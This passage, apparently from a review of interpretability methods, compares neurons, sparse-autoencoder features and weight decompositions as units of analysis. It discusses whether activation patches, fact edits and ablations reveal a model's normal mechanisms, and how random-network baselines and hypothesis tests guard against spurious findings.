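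### Replies to Cammarata

Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job has drawn several replies. The most detailed comes from inneratom-ai, who tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Of these, 17 were dense (without separate experts) and six were mixture-of-experts. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many of the most strongly activated neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

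The share of neurons needed falls as models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises about twentyfold. The other dense families show the same trend, to very different degrees:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
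| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers make it less likely that a person could follow everything a large model does on a token. They are weaker evidence about whether neurons are the right units, because the study didn't count how many autoencoder features the same models would need, and it ranked neurons by the size of their activations, which is only a rough guide to their effect. People also usually want to explain only part of a prediction, such as subject-verb agreement, for which Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons.

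The study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look selective, and so easier to read, because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. It is unknown whether this is also true of the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on what the token is. No labelling study has yet tested the 90% figure itself.

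*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 41%, in a simpler setting where networks learned from inputs that fall into clusters. In the version with SwiGLU neurons, about 249 of 4,096 neurons did nearly all the computation. Some 58% of these were specialised for one cluster, and 72% of the specialised neurons fired mainly on inputs from that cluster, so about 41% of the 249 met both conditions. A cluster of inputs is not the same thing as a job in a language model, so this doesn't refute the 90% figure, but it does show how much the result depends on what one counts.

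A different reply, from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that neurons may look simple because researchers inspected them on ordinary text. The post argues that the main reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests trying nonsense, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The worry about ordinary text is reasonable, because Bolukbasi and colleagues saw meanings change between collections of sentences. Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote new inputs, but these only partly address the worry, because they can't reveal a second job that appears only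 in unusual text.

The broadest objection is that complex behaviour would remain unexplained even if we knew exactly what every neuron responds to. Someone could know this for all 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit and still not know how they combine to produce "Austin", and deciding whether to deceive a user presumably involves far more. This is a fair objection to the claim that describing neurons is enough, but it doesn't favour directions, because someone with a list of features would still have to work out how they combine.

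### Dividing the weights instead

Neurons and directions both divide a model's activations. A third option, parameter decomposition, divides its weights. It writes the full set of weights W as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

and looks for simple components P such that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Each component is then a candidate mechanism, such as the weights that recall one fact about elephants, and it can run through many neurons and several layers.

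The argument for dividing a model's weights into components starts from a model that represents an elephant as the sum of "grey", "big", "mammal" and other attributes. Some later circuits read a single attribute, while others respond to the whole combination, for instance to recall that elephants are supposedly afraid of mice. If researchers describe the activations with attribute directions, they need a long list of attributes to describe each circuit about elephants. If they use a direction for each animal, they need a long list of animals to describe each circuit that reads an attribute. Dividing the weights avoids this choice because each circuit becomes a component that reads whatever direction it uses. Critics reply that such a model has no separate concept of an elephant, so the long list of attributes is the correct description. Even people who find the approach promising have been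 unsure whether it will work on large models.

*DUNE* (2026) divides weights more cautiously, one unit at a time. It groups the texts that activate a unit by what contributes to the activation, then splits the unit's incoming weights into subunits that add up to the original. A unit that activates for both Colorado and tornadoes could be split into two. So far, its tests on language models cover entries of the MLP's output vector, the same kind of unit that made neurons look bad in earlier work on circuits.

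### An experiment that could settle it

In most of these comparisons, the methods differ in more than the unit they use. Some learned from labelled examples and others didn't, and the studies defined "neuron" differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and calls for comparisons with neurons and other units to establish what the autoencoder adds. Such comparisons would have to keep everything except the unit the same.

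One could take an MLP layer of a modern dense model and divide its activations in three ways: into neuron poles, into the features of an autoencoder trained on those activations, and along the axes of a random rotation. The same AI agents would describe the units of each kind, with the same limit on the total length of the descriptions. A judge model that saw only the descriptions and a text would then predict all the activations, and the rest of the model would run on a layer output rebuilt from these predictions. The score for each set of descriptions would be the share of the damage from ablating the layer that it repairs. Tigges and colleagues did something similar for one neuron at a time. Replacing the whole layer would let errors add up, and anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct would lower its score.

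If neurons did at least as well as features, and the rotated axes did much worse, Cammarata would be right about that layer. If features did clearly better, neurons would be the wrong unit even if most of them were readable. If all three repaired little, neither list of labels would amount to an understanding of the layer. The texts should include plenty of rare facts and the unusual inputs that testingthewaters lists, because under superposition, neurons should be hardest to describe where a model stores many things that seldom occur together. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with autoencoders of several sizes, and in more than one layer and model. Even then, the results would cover only the MLPs, and directions could still be the best units for the residual stream.

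## Whether a successful patch shows what the model normally does

In the *MIB* tests, distributed alignment search did best because swaps along its learned directions most often gave the expected answer. But a patch can put a model into a state that no real input produces, and the rest of the model may then respond through a route it never normally uses. A patch may also change nothing even though the model relies on the patched component, because later layers make up for the loss or because the effect depends on a second component that the patch left unchanged. How much patching can establish about a mechanism depends on how common these problems are and whether researchers can detect them.

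### A direction made of two useless parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch along a single direction can succeed for the wrong reason. For the patch to work, the two runs must have different projections on the direction, or there is nothing to copy, and later layers must respond to a change along it. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two parts, neither of which carries information from the input to the output. One part varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning that its value never affects the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it stays the same on real inputs, although later layers would respond if it changed.

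Let u be a disconnected direction and v a dormant one at right angles to it. The direction halfway between them is (u + v)/√2. If the activations in the two runs differ by k along u and by nothing along v, their projections on the halfway direction differ by k/√2, so the patch adds

(k/√2) × (u + v)/√2 = (k/2)u + (k/2)v

The first term doesn't affect later layers, but the second does, by changing a value that had been constant. Patching along u or v alone would have no effect, because later layers don't use the value along u, and the value along v was the same in both runs.

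Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three neurons. For an input x, the neurons have activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is h₃ + 2h₂, so the network returns x, and the information passes through h₃. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because its activation is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on −1, which gives the state (−1, 0, −1), and patch in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on +1. The projections of the two states on this direction are −0.71 and 0.71. The patch therefore adds 1.41 times the direction, which is (1, 1, 0), and the state becomes (0, 1, −1). The output is now −1 + 2 × 1, or +1, exactly as if we had patched h₃, although h₃ hasn't changed. Other patches from the same run give these results:

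| What is patched | New state | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | +2 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | +2 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, −1) | −3 | −2 |
| The whole state | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | +2 |

The MLP layers of a transformer have many disconnected directions. If two neurons had the same output vector, raising one activation and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the layer's output unchanged. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer but only 768 entries in its residual stream, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of activation space, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later.

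Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever an early component sends a feature to a later one through the residual stream. An MLP layer between them reads the stream, so some of its activations vary with the feature, even if only in ways that don't affect the layer's output. A different change to its activations would write the feature's direction into the stream. Combining these two kinds of change gives a direction that seems to carry the feature, regardless of what the layer actually does.

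### The indirect-object test

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the order of the names, one among this MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream just after the layer. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100% the model gives both names the same logit, and above 100% it gives the wrong name the higher one.

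| What is patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the MLP direction has much less effect once the part of the direction that cannot influence the output is removed. Patching all of the layer's neurons slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. The layer's output normally contains little information about the order of the names, but after the direction is patched, it strongly indicates the wrong order.

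The direction worked on names, objects, places and a sentence pattern that were not used to find it, so it did not just fit its training examples. But when the researchers gave the MLP random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output, the search found a direction with a larger effect. The result therefore depends more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer has learned.

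Makelov and colleagues use the residual stream direction as their example of success. All the information that earlier layers have gathered at the last token must pass through this point, so a patch here cannot open a route that the model doesn't normally use. They also calculated, without a search, which direction most influences the name movers' choice between the two names. Its projection on the learned direction is 0.78, while random directions would typically give about 0.03. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as the circuit requires.

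Removing the disconnected part is a less decisive test in the residual stream, because no direction there is disconnected from every later component. The researchers counted a part as disconnected if the three main name movers couldn't read it, so the 127.5% figure depends on the circuit being roughly right.

### Why editing a fact doesn't locate it

A similar problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues used noisy prompts to trace facts mainly to early and middle MLP layers. They also built ROME, which changes a fact by adjusting one MLP layer's output weights. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there.

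Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion weights. They edited each fact in several layers and scored an edit by how far it raised the probability p of a new, false answer:

score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edit scores averaged 99% in layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last. In layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where tracing had found a stronger effect (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

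The scores were so close to 100% that tracing had little variation to predict. But if an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues did find a connection between tracing results and editing success in a variant of the task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Even in that variant, someone choosing a layer to edit would have done better to ignore the tracing results.

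Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. A ROME edit makes the layer add one fixed vector, scaled by how far its activations lie along a certain direction. A patch along one direction works in roughly the same way. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the researchers found patches of this kind that closely matched ROME's edits, but none scored above 0.1% without its disconnected part. So an edit can succeed by activating a dormant route. That isn't a fault in an edit, which is meant to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

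### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed distributed alignment search, rejected the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They repeated the indirect-object experiment and got almost the same results. Patches along a learned direction produced the predicted name 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in that layer's MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two sides therefore agree about the layer but disagree about what its learned direction shows.

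Wu and colleagues think the search has failed if the direction it finds changes the answer this rarely. They often see rates near 85%, as in the Alpaca study, and nobody using their measure would have accepted this direction. They argue that the fall in the logit difference looks more impressive than it is, because it can be large even when the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would halve, but the model would still give the same answer.

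Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several heads signal the order of the names, so changing one component will seldom change the answer, even if that component matters. The effect they measured was also larger than the one in the example with probabilities near one half. For a sentence with a typical logit difference of 3.3, a 46.7% fall in that difference would take the right name from about 27 times as likely as the wrong one to about 6 times as likely.

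A high success rate isn't a complete safeguard either. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that changed a model's answer about a landmark from "Paris" to "Rome". These usually worked until the researchers removed the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return whatever answer the other prompt had, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a good objection to the experiment on facts, but it doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new sentences.

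Wu and colleagues also argue that the diagnostic check rejects directions that are plainly right. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction is disconnected. Wu and colleagues split the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would class h₃ as an illusion too.

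The 20% comes from leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. If the remainder is rescaled to that length, h₃ keeps 100% of its effect, but so does the illusory direction. The network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it, and the remainder of any other direction must lie along that direction. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the three-neuron network. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where an MLP layer can affect the residual stream in 768 dimensions.

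The inputs and earlier weights determine how activations vary, and this variation can include directions that have no effect on later layers. In the three-neuron network, the state always lies along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected neuron. A disconnected part therefore does not by itself show that a direction is wrong.

It isn't clear that the three-neuron network has a true route and a false one. We could describe its state with new axes, one of them along (1, 1, 0)/√2. That axis would carry the whole signal, and we could choose the other two so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. The network has no nonlinear function that would make the original axes a better choice. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

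Makelov and colleagues make the same observation about their example, but they argue that GPT-2 small is different. The MLP direction would look natural there only on axes that mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and these parts of the model seem to do different jobs. They also doubt that the layer contains two real signals that cancel, as the patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 do in the table, because their argument predicts such a pair in every MLP layer between the two groups of heads, even in layers with random weights.

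Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "latent causal structure" rather than an illusion. That is reasonable if they mean only that a change in this layer can make the model act as if the names had switched places. But the results for the whole layer and for random weights are strong evidence against the claim that the model normally tracks the names' order there.

### How training inflates an effect

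Both sides of this dispute study directions trained to change the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how much of such a direction's effect comes from the model and how much from the training. As a baseline, they patched the whole state at the same place, which involves no training and copies everything the model has computed there.

For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d is approximately

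effect = (g · d) × (Δ · d)

where Δ is the difference between the two runs' states and g says how fast the output changes with each coordinate. If we add up the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions, we get g · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-neuron network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ form such a set, and their effects of +2, −2 and +2 add up to the +2 of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others push the output back.

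Suppose that a variable moves the state by Δ = (1, 0) and that the output responds equally to both coordinates, so g = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does patching along Δ. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out a perpendicular direction with an effect of −0.207. Training for a larger effect will therefore select the halfway direction, even though the variable lies along Δ. If g is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe.

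The usual training objective for distributed alignment search rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer, so a larger effect always scores better. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 14 models with up to 32 billion weights. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Patching only the learned directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the input, the patch's effect was typically within 3% of that target.

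They found the same pattern inside six small models. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no detectable effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of the changes at these 4,300 places were small, typically 4% of the effect of changing the input.

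Some of the differences were large. Given a positive movie review, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to say whether the movie was great or terrible. At a verb in layer 10, patching in the whole state from a negative review had 9% of the effect of replacing the review itself, while patching only the learned direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their original values, the direction's effect fell from 86% to 9%. Patching the direction had mostly worked by changing how much later tokens attended to other tokens, which patching the whole state did not do.

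This affects how to read benchmarks. *CausalGym* ranks methods by the size of their effects, and distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high on it as patching the whole state. The ranking rewards a method for seeking large effects, whether or not it has found the right direction. *MIB* mostly counts correct answers, which can hide the difference in effect size. On some of its tasks, patching the whole state is bound to fail because it also changes facts that should stay the same.

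Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state, but they do not claim to settle the dispute about illusions. Their comparison can detect the illusion in the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, where the direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole state −8%. It misses the illusion in the three-neuron network, where the two effects are equal. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated unexpectedly has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so a direction can be well placed and still have an exaggerated effect.

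### When later layers hide the damage

Patching a whole component can make it seem less important than it is, because the rest of the model may compensate. GPT-2 small's backup name movers were an early example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 prompts about facts and a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original answer before and after the replacement.

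In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. When the researchers replaced middle layers, the two reactions together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

With compensation of that size, removing a layer that adds 2 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. A researcher who ranked layers by ablation would place it below a layer that adds 1 and has no backup. In the extreme case, a later layer adds nothing when the first layer works normally, but fully replaces the first layer's contribution when it is missing. Ablating the first layer would then have no effect on the logit, even though that layer raises it in a normal run.

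Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes damages a component and so favors networks that can cope with the damage, but they didn't test this. Their 2023 experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt. Research on how layers correct one another has continued, for example in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

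Measuring what a layer adds directly to the answer avoids this problem but misses the layer's indirect effects. In the Chinchilla model, the early layers added almost nothing directly, yet replacing them did great damage because later layers depend on their output. Researchers need both measurements to tell a layer with no role from one with a backup. They therefore need the experiment with random weights, as well as the −8% for GPT-2 small's MLP, to show that the layer plays no part.

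### Interactions that single patches miss

Another kind of false negative arises when the effect of one component depends on the state of another. Kadu and colleagues counted how many such interactions single patches can miss. Take two heads, A and B, with A feeding B, and summarise their outputs as the numbers a and b. Suppose that the logit difference is a cubic function of the two. Such a function has ten coefficients, one for each of the terms

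1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab², b³

If B's output depends linearly on A's, patching A moves the pair (a, b) along one line, and patching B moves it along another. A cubic function has four coefficients along a line, so each line provides four independent measurements. The lines cross at the clean run and share one measurement, so together they provide seven and leave three of the ten dimensions undetermined. When b normally equals a and both are 0 in the clean run, the undetermined terms are a(b − a), a²(b − a) and ab(b − a), since each is zero on both lines.

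With five heads there are 56 coefficients, but patching one head at a time covers only five lines through the same point, which provide 16 measurements. That leaves 40 of the 56 dimensions, or 71%, undetermined. With ten heads the share would be 89%. A 26-head circuit, like the one for indirect objects, could have many interactions that no single-head patch would reveal.

These counts apply to exact straight-line connections, which real models only approximate. If the signal passes through the kind of rescaling step that transformers use between layers, only terms of degree five or higher can remain completely hidden. If it passes through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no terms can remain completely hidden.

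Kadu and colleagues' two-site test measures one directly. It needs four values of the logit difference Y:

interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

To change only A, the experimenter must hold B at its clean output instead of letting it recompute. Suppose Y is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.5 when only B changes, so B's effect is −1. If Y is 3.0 when only A changes and 2.1 when both change, B's effect is −0.9 once A has changed. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.1, which is 10% of the size of B's original effect.

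This test gave the median of 2.62% for the S-inhibition heads and name movers, but in half of the runs, the worst of the 256 combinations tested reached at least 17.4% of the name mover's effect. Kadu and colleagues set the limits for their repetition on new prompts after seeing the first results. Their comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most interactions there were too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

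Because the test holds the name mover's output fixed, it shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively, but not how the S-inhibition heads change a name mover's output, which is supposed to be their main function. Kadu and colleagues also could not avoid running the extra patches. When they fitted a cubic function to the single patches and used it to predict the interactions, its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with about 0.01 for predicting zero every time.

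### Checks that make a patching claim stronger

A researcher who wants to claim that a model uses a direction can run several checks:

| Check | Result that counts against the claim | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole state at the same place | The direction has a much larger effect | A wrong direction whose effect happens to be the right size |
| Remove the disconnected part and patch the rest at length one | Most of the effect disappears | Errors in the residual stream, where little or nothing is fully disconnected |
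| Test new facts, names and sentence patterns | The effect disappears | Wrong directions that generalise, like the one in GPT-2 small's MLP |
| Hold later attention weights fixed | The part of the effect beyond the whole state's disappears | Inflated effects that don't depend on attention |
| Identify the components that write to the direction and read from it | The components on the supposed route do neither | Other routes that carry the same information |

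The last check takes the most work but comes closest to showing what the model normally does, because it is done on the model as it runs on ordinary inputs. It is also the reason to trust the residual stream direction in GPT-2 small more than its score alone would justify.

If a patch has no effect, the researcher should measure whether later layers changed their contributions, and patch the component and its likely backups together. If a claim combines the effects of several components, the researcher should run the two-site test on the most important connections. Kadu and colleagues also recommend recording the internal states that the patches reach, so that researchers can tell which explanations the experiment could distinguish before they look at the outputs. They advise setting the candidate explanations and the limits for success in advance.

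Most of this takes little compute. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison, including the run with attention held fixed, takes at most five patched runs of the model for each pair of inputs.

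## Whether the same result could come from chance or an untrained network

Some of the strongest evidence against the learned direction in GPT-2 small's MLP came from a control experiment in which Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights. The same search still found a direction that affected the model's choice of name. Researchers who use a control like this treat an interpretation as a statistical hypothesis, stating what they claim, what they compare it with, and which result would make them drop the claim.

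Suppose researchers claim that layer 6 of a model has learned to represent whether a film review is positive, because a linear probe sorts 65% of new reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The null hypothesis is that the claim is false and the 65% has a less interesting explanation. The p-value is how often a result at least this good would occur if the null hypothesis were true, and by convention researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. The less interesting explanation could be luck, or it could be information that an untrained network would pass on just as well. A test for luck alone can't exclude the second possibility.

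### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. This analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests.

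Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose someone probes 12 layers of a network for 50 concepts, none of which the network represents. At the 5% significance level, each of the 600 tests has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding by luck, so on average 30 will succeed. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which makes the number vary more from study to study but doesn't change the average.

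Now suppose that 20 of the 600 effects are real and that the tests detect 80% of them. The study will report 16 real effects and 29 false ones (5% of the other 580), so nearly two thirds of its 45 findings will be false. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each p-value must then be below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. However, the study will miss more effects that are real but weak.

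### Sentiment in a network with random weights

Méloux and colleagues got seemingly meaningful results from a copy of BERT whose weights were all random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main components of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

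A correction for multiple tests might remove some of the correlations, but it wouldn't help with the probe, because the probe doesn't succeed by chance. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and the average of those vectors over a sentence keeps traces of its words. The probe can learn that traces of "awful" go with negative reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing.

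In a later revision of the paper, Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. Estimation error comes from having too little data. Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when a researcher looks for a single direction that represents character count, but the counts lie on a curve. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what they claim. The salmon result was an estimation error. The random BERT result is mainly a mismatch, because a probe that beats guessing shows that information is present, but researchers usually claim that training put it there. More data would not fix this mistake and would make it look more convincing.

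Their proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any B. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, a finding passes at the 5% level only if at most four of the random networks match the real network.

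When Méloux and colleagues applied the test to a trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample or a better way of combining the tokens might have confirmed it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

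A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random networks used for comparison kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers accounted for clearly more than random ones. So the trained layers contribute something, but much of what looks like a map inside the model is already in its word vectors.

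This test is hard to combine with a correction for many comparisons. With 600 probes, the corrected threshold is 0.05/600, or 1/12,000, so a probe can pass only if it is compared with at least 11,999 random networks. If the scores are on a common scale, researchers can use fewer random networks by recording each one's highest score across the 600 probes and comparing the real network's scores with those maxima.

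### Readable features in random transformers

High scores for readability can also come from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector each time a token appeared.

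A language model described each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores, and only the control scored close to chance. Detection scores and measures of how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations didn't separate the trained networks from the random ones either. In the smallest models, though, the random networks scored lower.

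The measure that did separate them was how many different tokens a feature responds to. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 if it fires on only one token and 2.08 if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the random ones. One feature of a random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was about people or bodies with authority over something, which sounds like a concept but doesn't describe what the feature does.

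An autoencoder may find such features in a random network because the network preserves the structure of its input. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The new vector is still a sum of a few directions, now columns of WD, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause and leave open how much it explains.

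They conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, and that researchers should routinely report the score for a random network next to it. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models, where they also saw features that covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Detection scores for descriptions of neurons also need to be compared with scores from a random network.

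Trained and untrained networks differ in how many features come back when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. About 52% of the features had a close match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% had one in 5% or fewer. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the feature descriptions could still get high detection scores.

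It is also possible to keep the trained model and randomise the autoencoder instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to those values, and compared them with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
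| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These baselines are less random than they sound. One that matched the full autoencoders on interpretability let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then end up with a projection of 0.6 on it, so the baseline could still learn a lot. The result still counts against the measures, because a restriction that ought to matter barely changed the scores. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four kinds of autoencoder rebuilt about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

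### Three null hypotheses for a circuit

Circuits need a comparison as much as features do, since a faithfulness score of 87% means little unless one knows what other sets of components would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the claim "this is the circuit" into three null hypotheses:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit is about as likely to do the task better than the full model as to do it worse. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
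- **Independence.** Once the circuit has been knocked out, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model does on it. Any relation would mean that the rest still carries information relevant to the task.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant one would. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured the change, and they did this 1,000 to 10,000 times. A circuit connection passes unless the data show that removing it fails to beat 90% of these changes. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

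They tested two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None; the outputs are identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
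| Indirect objects, in GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing "from 1973 to 19" with a later year, in GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

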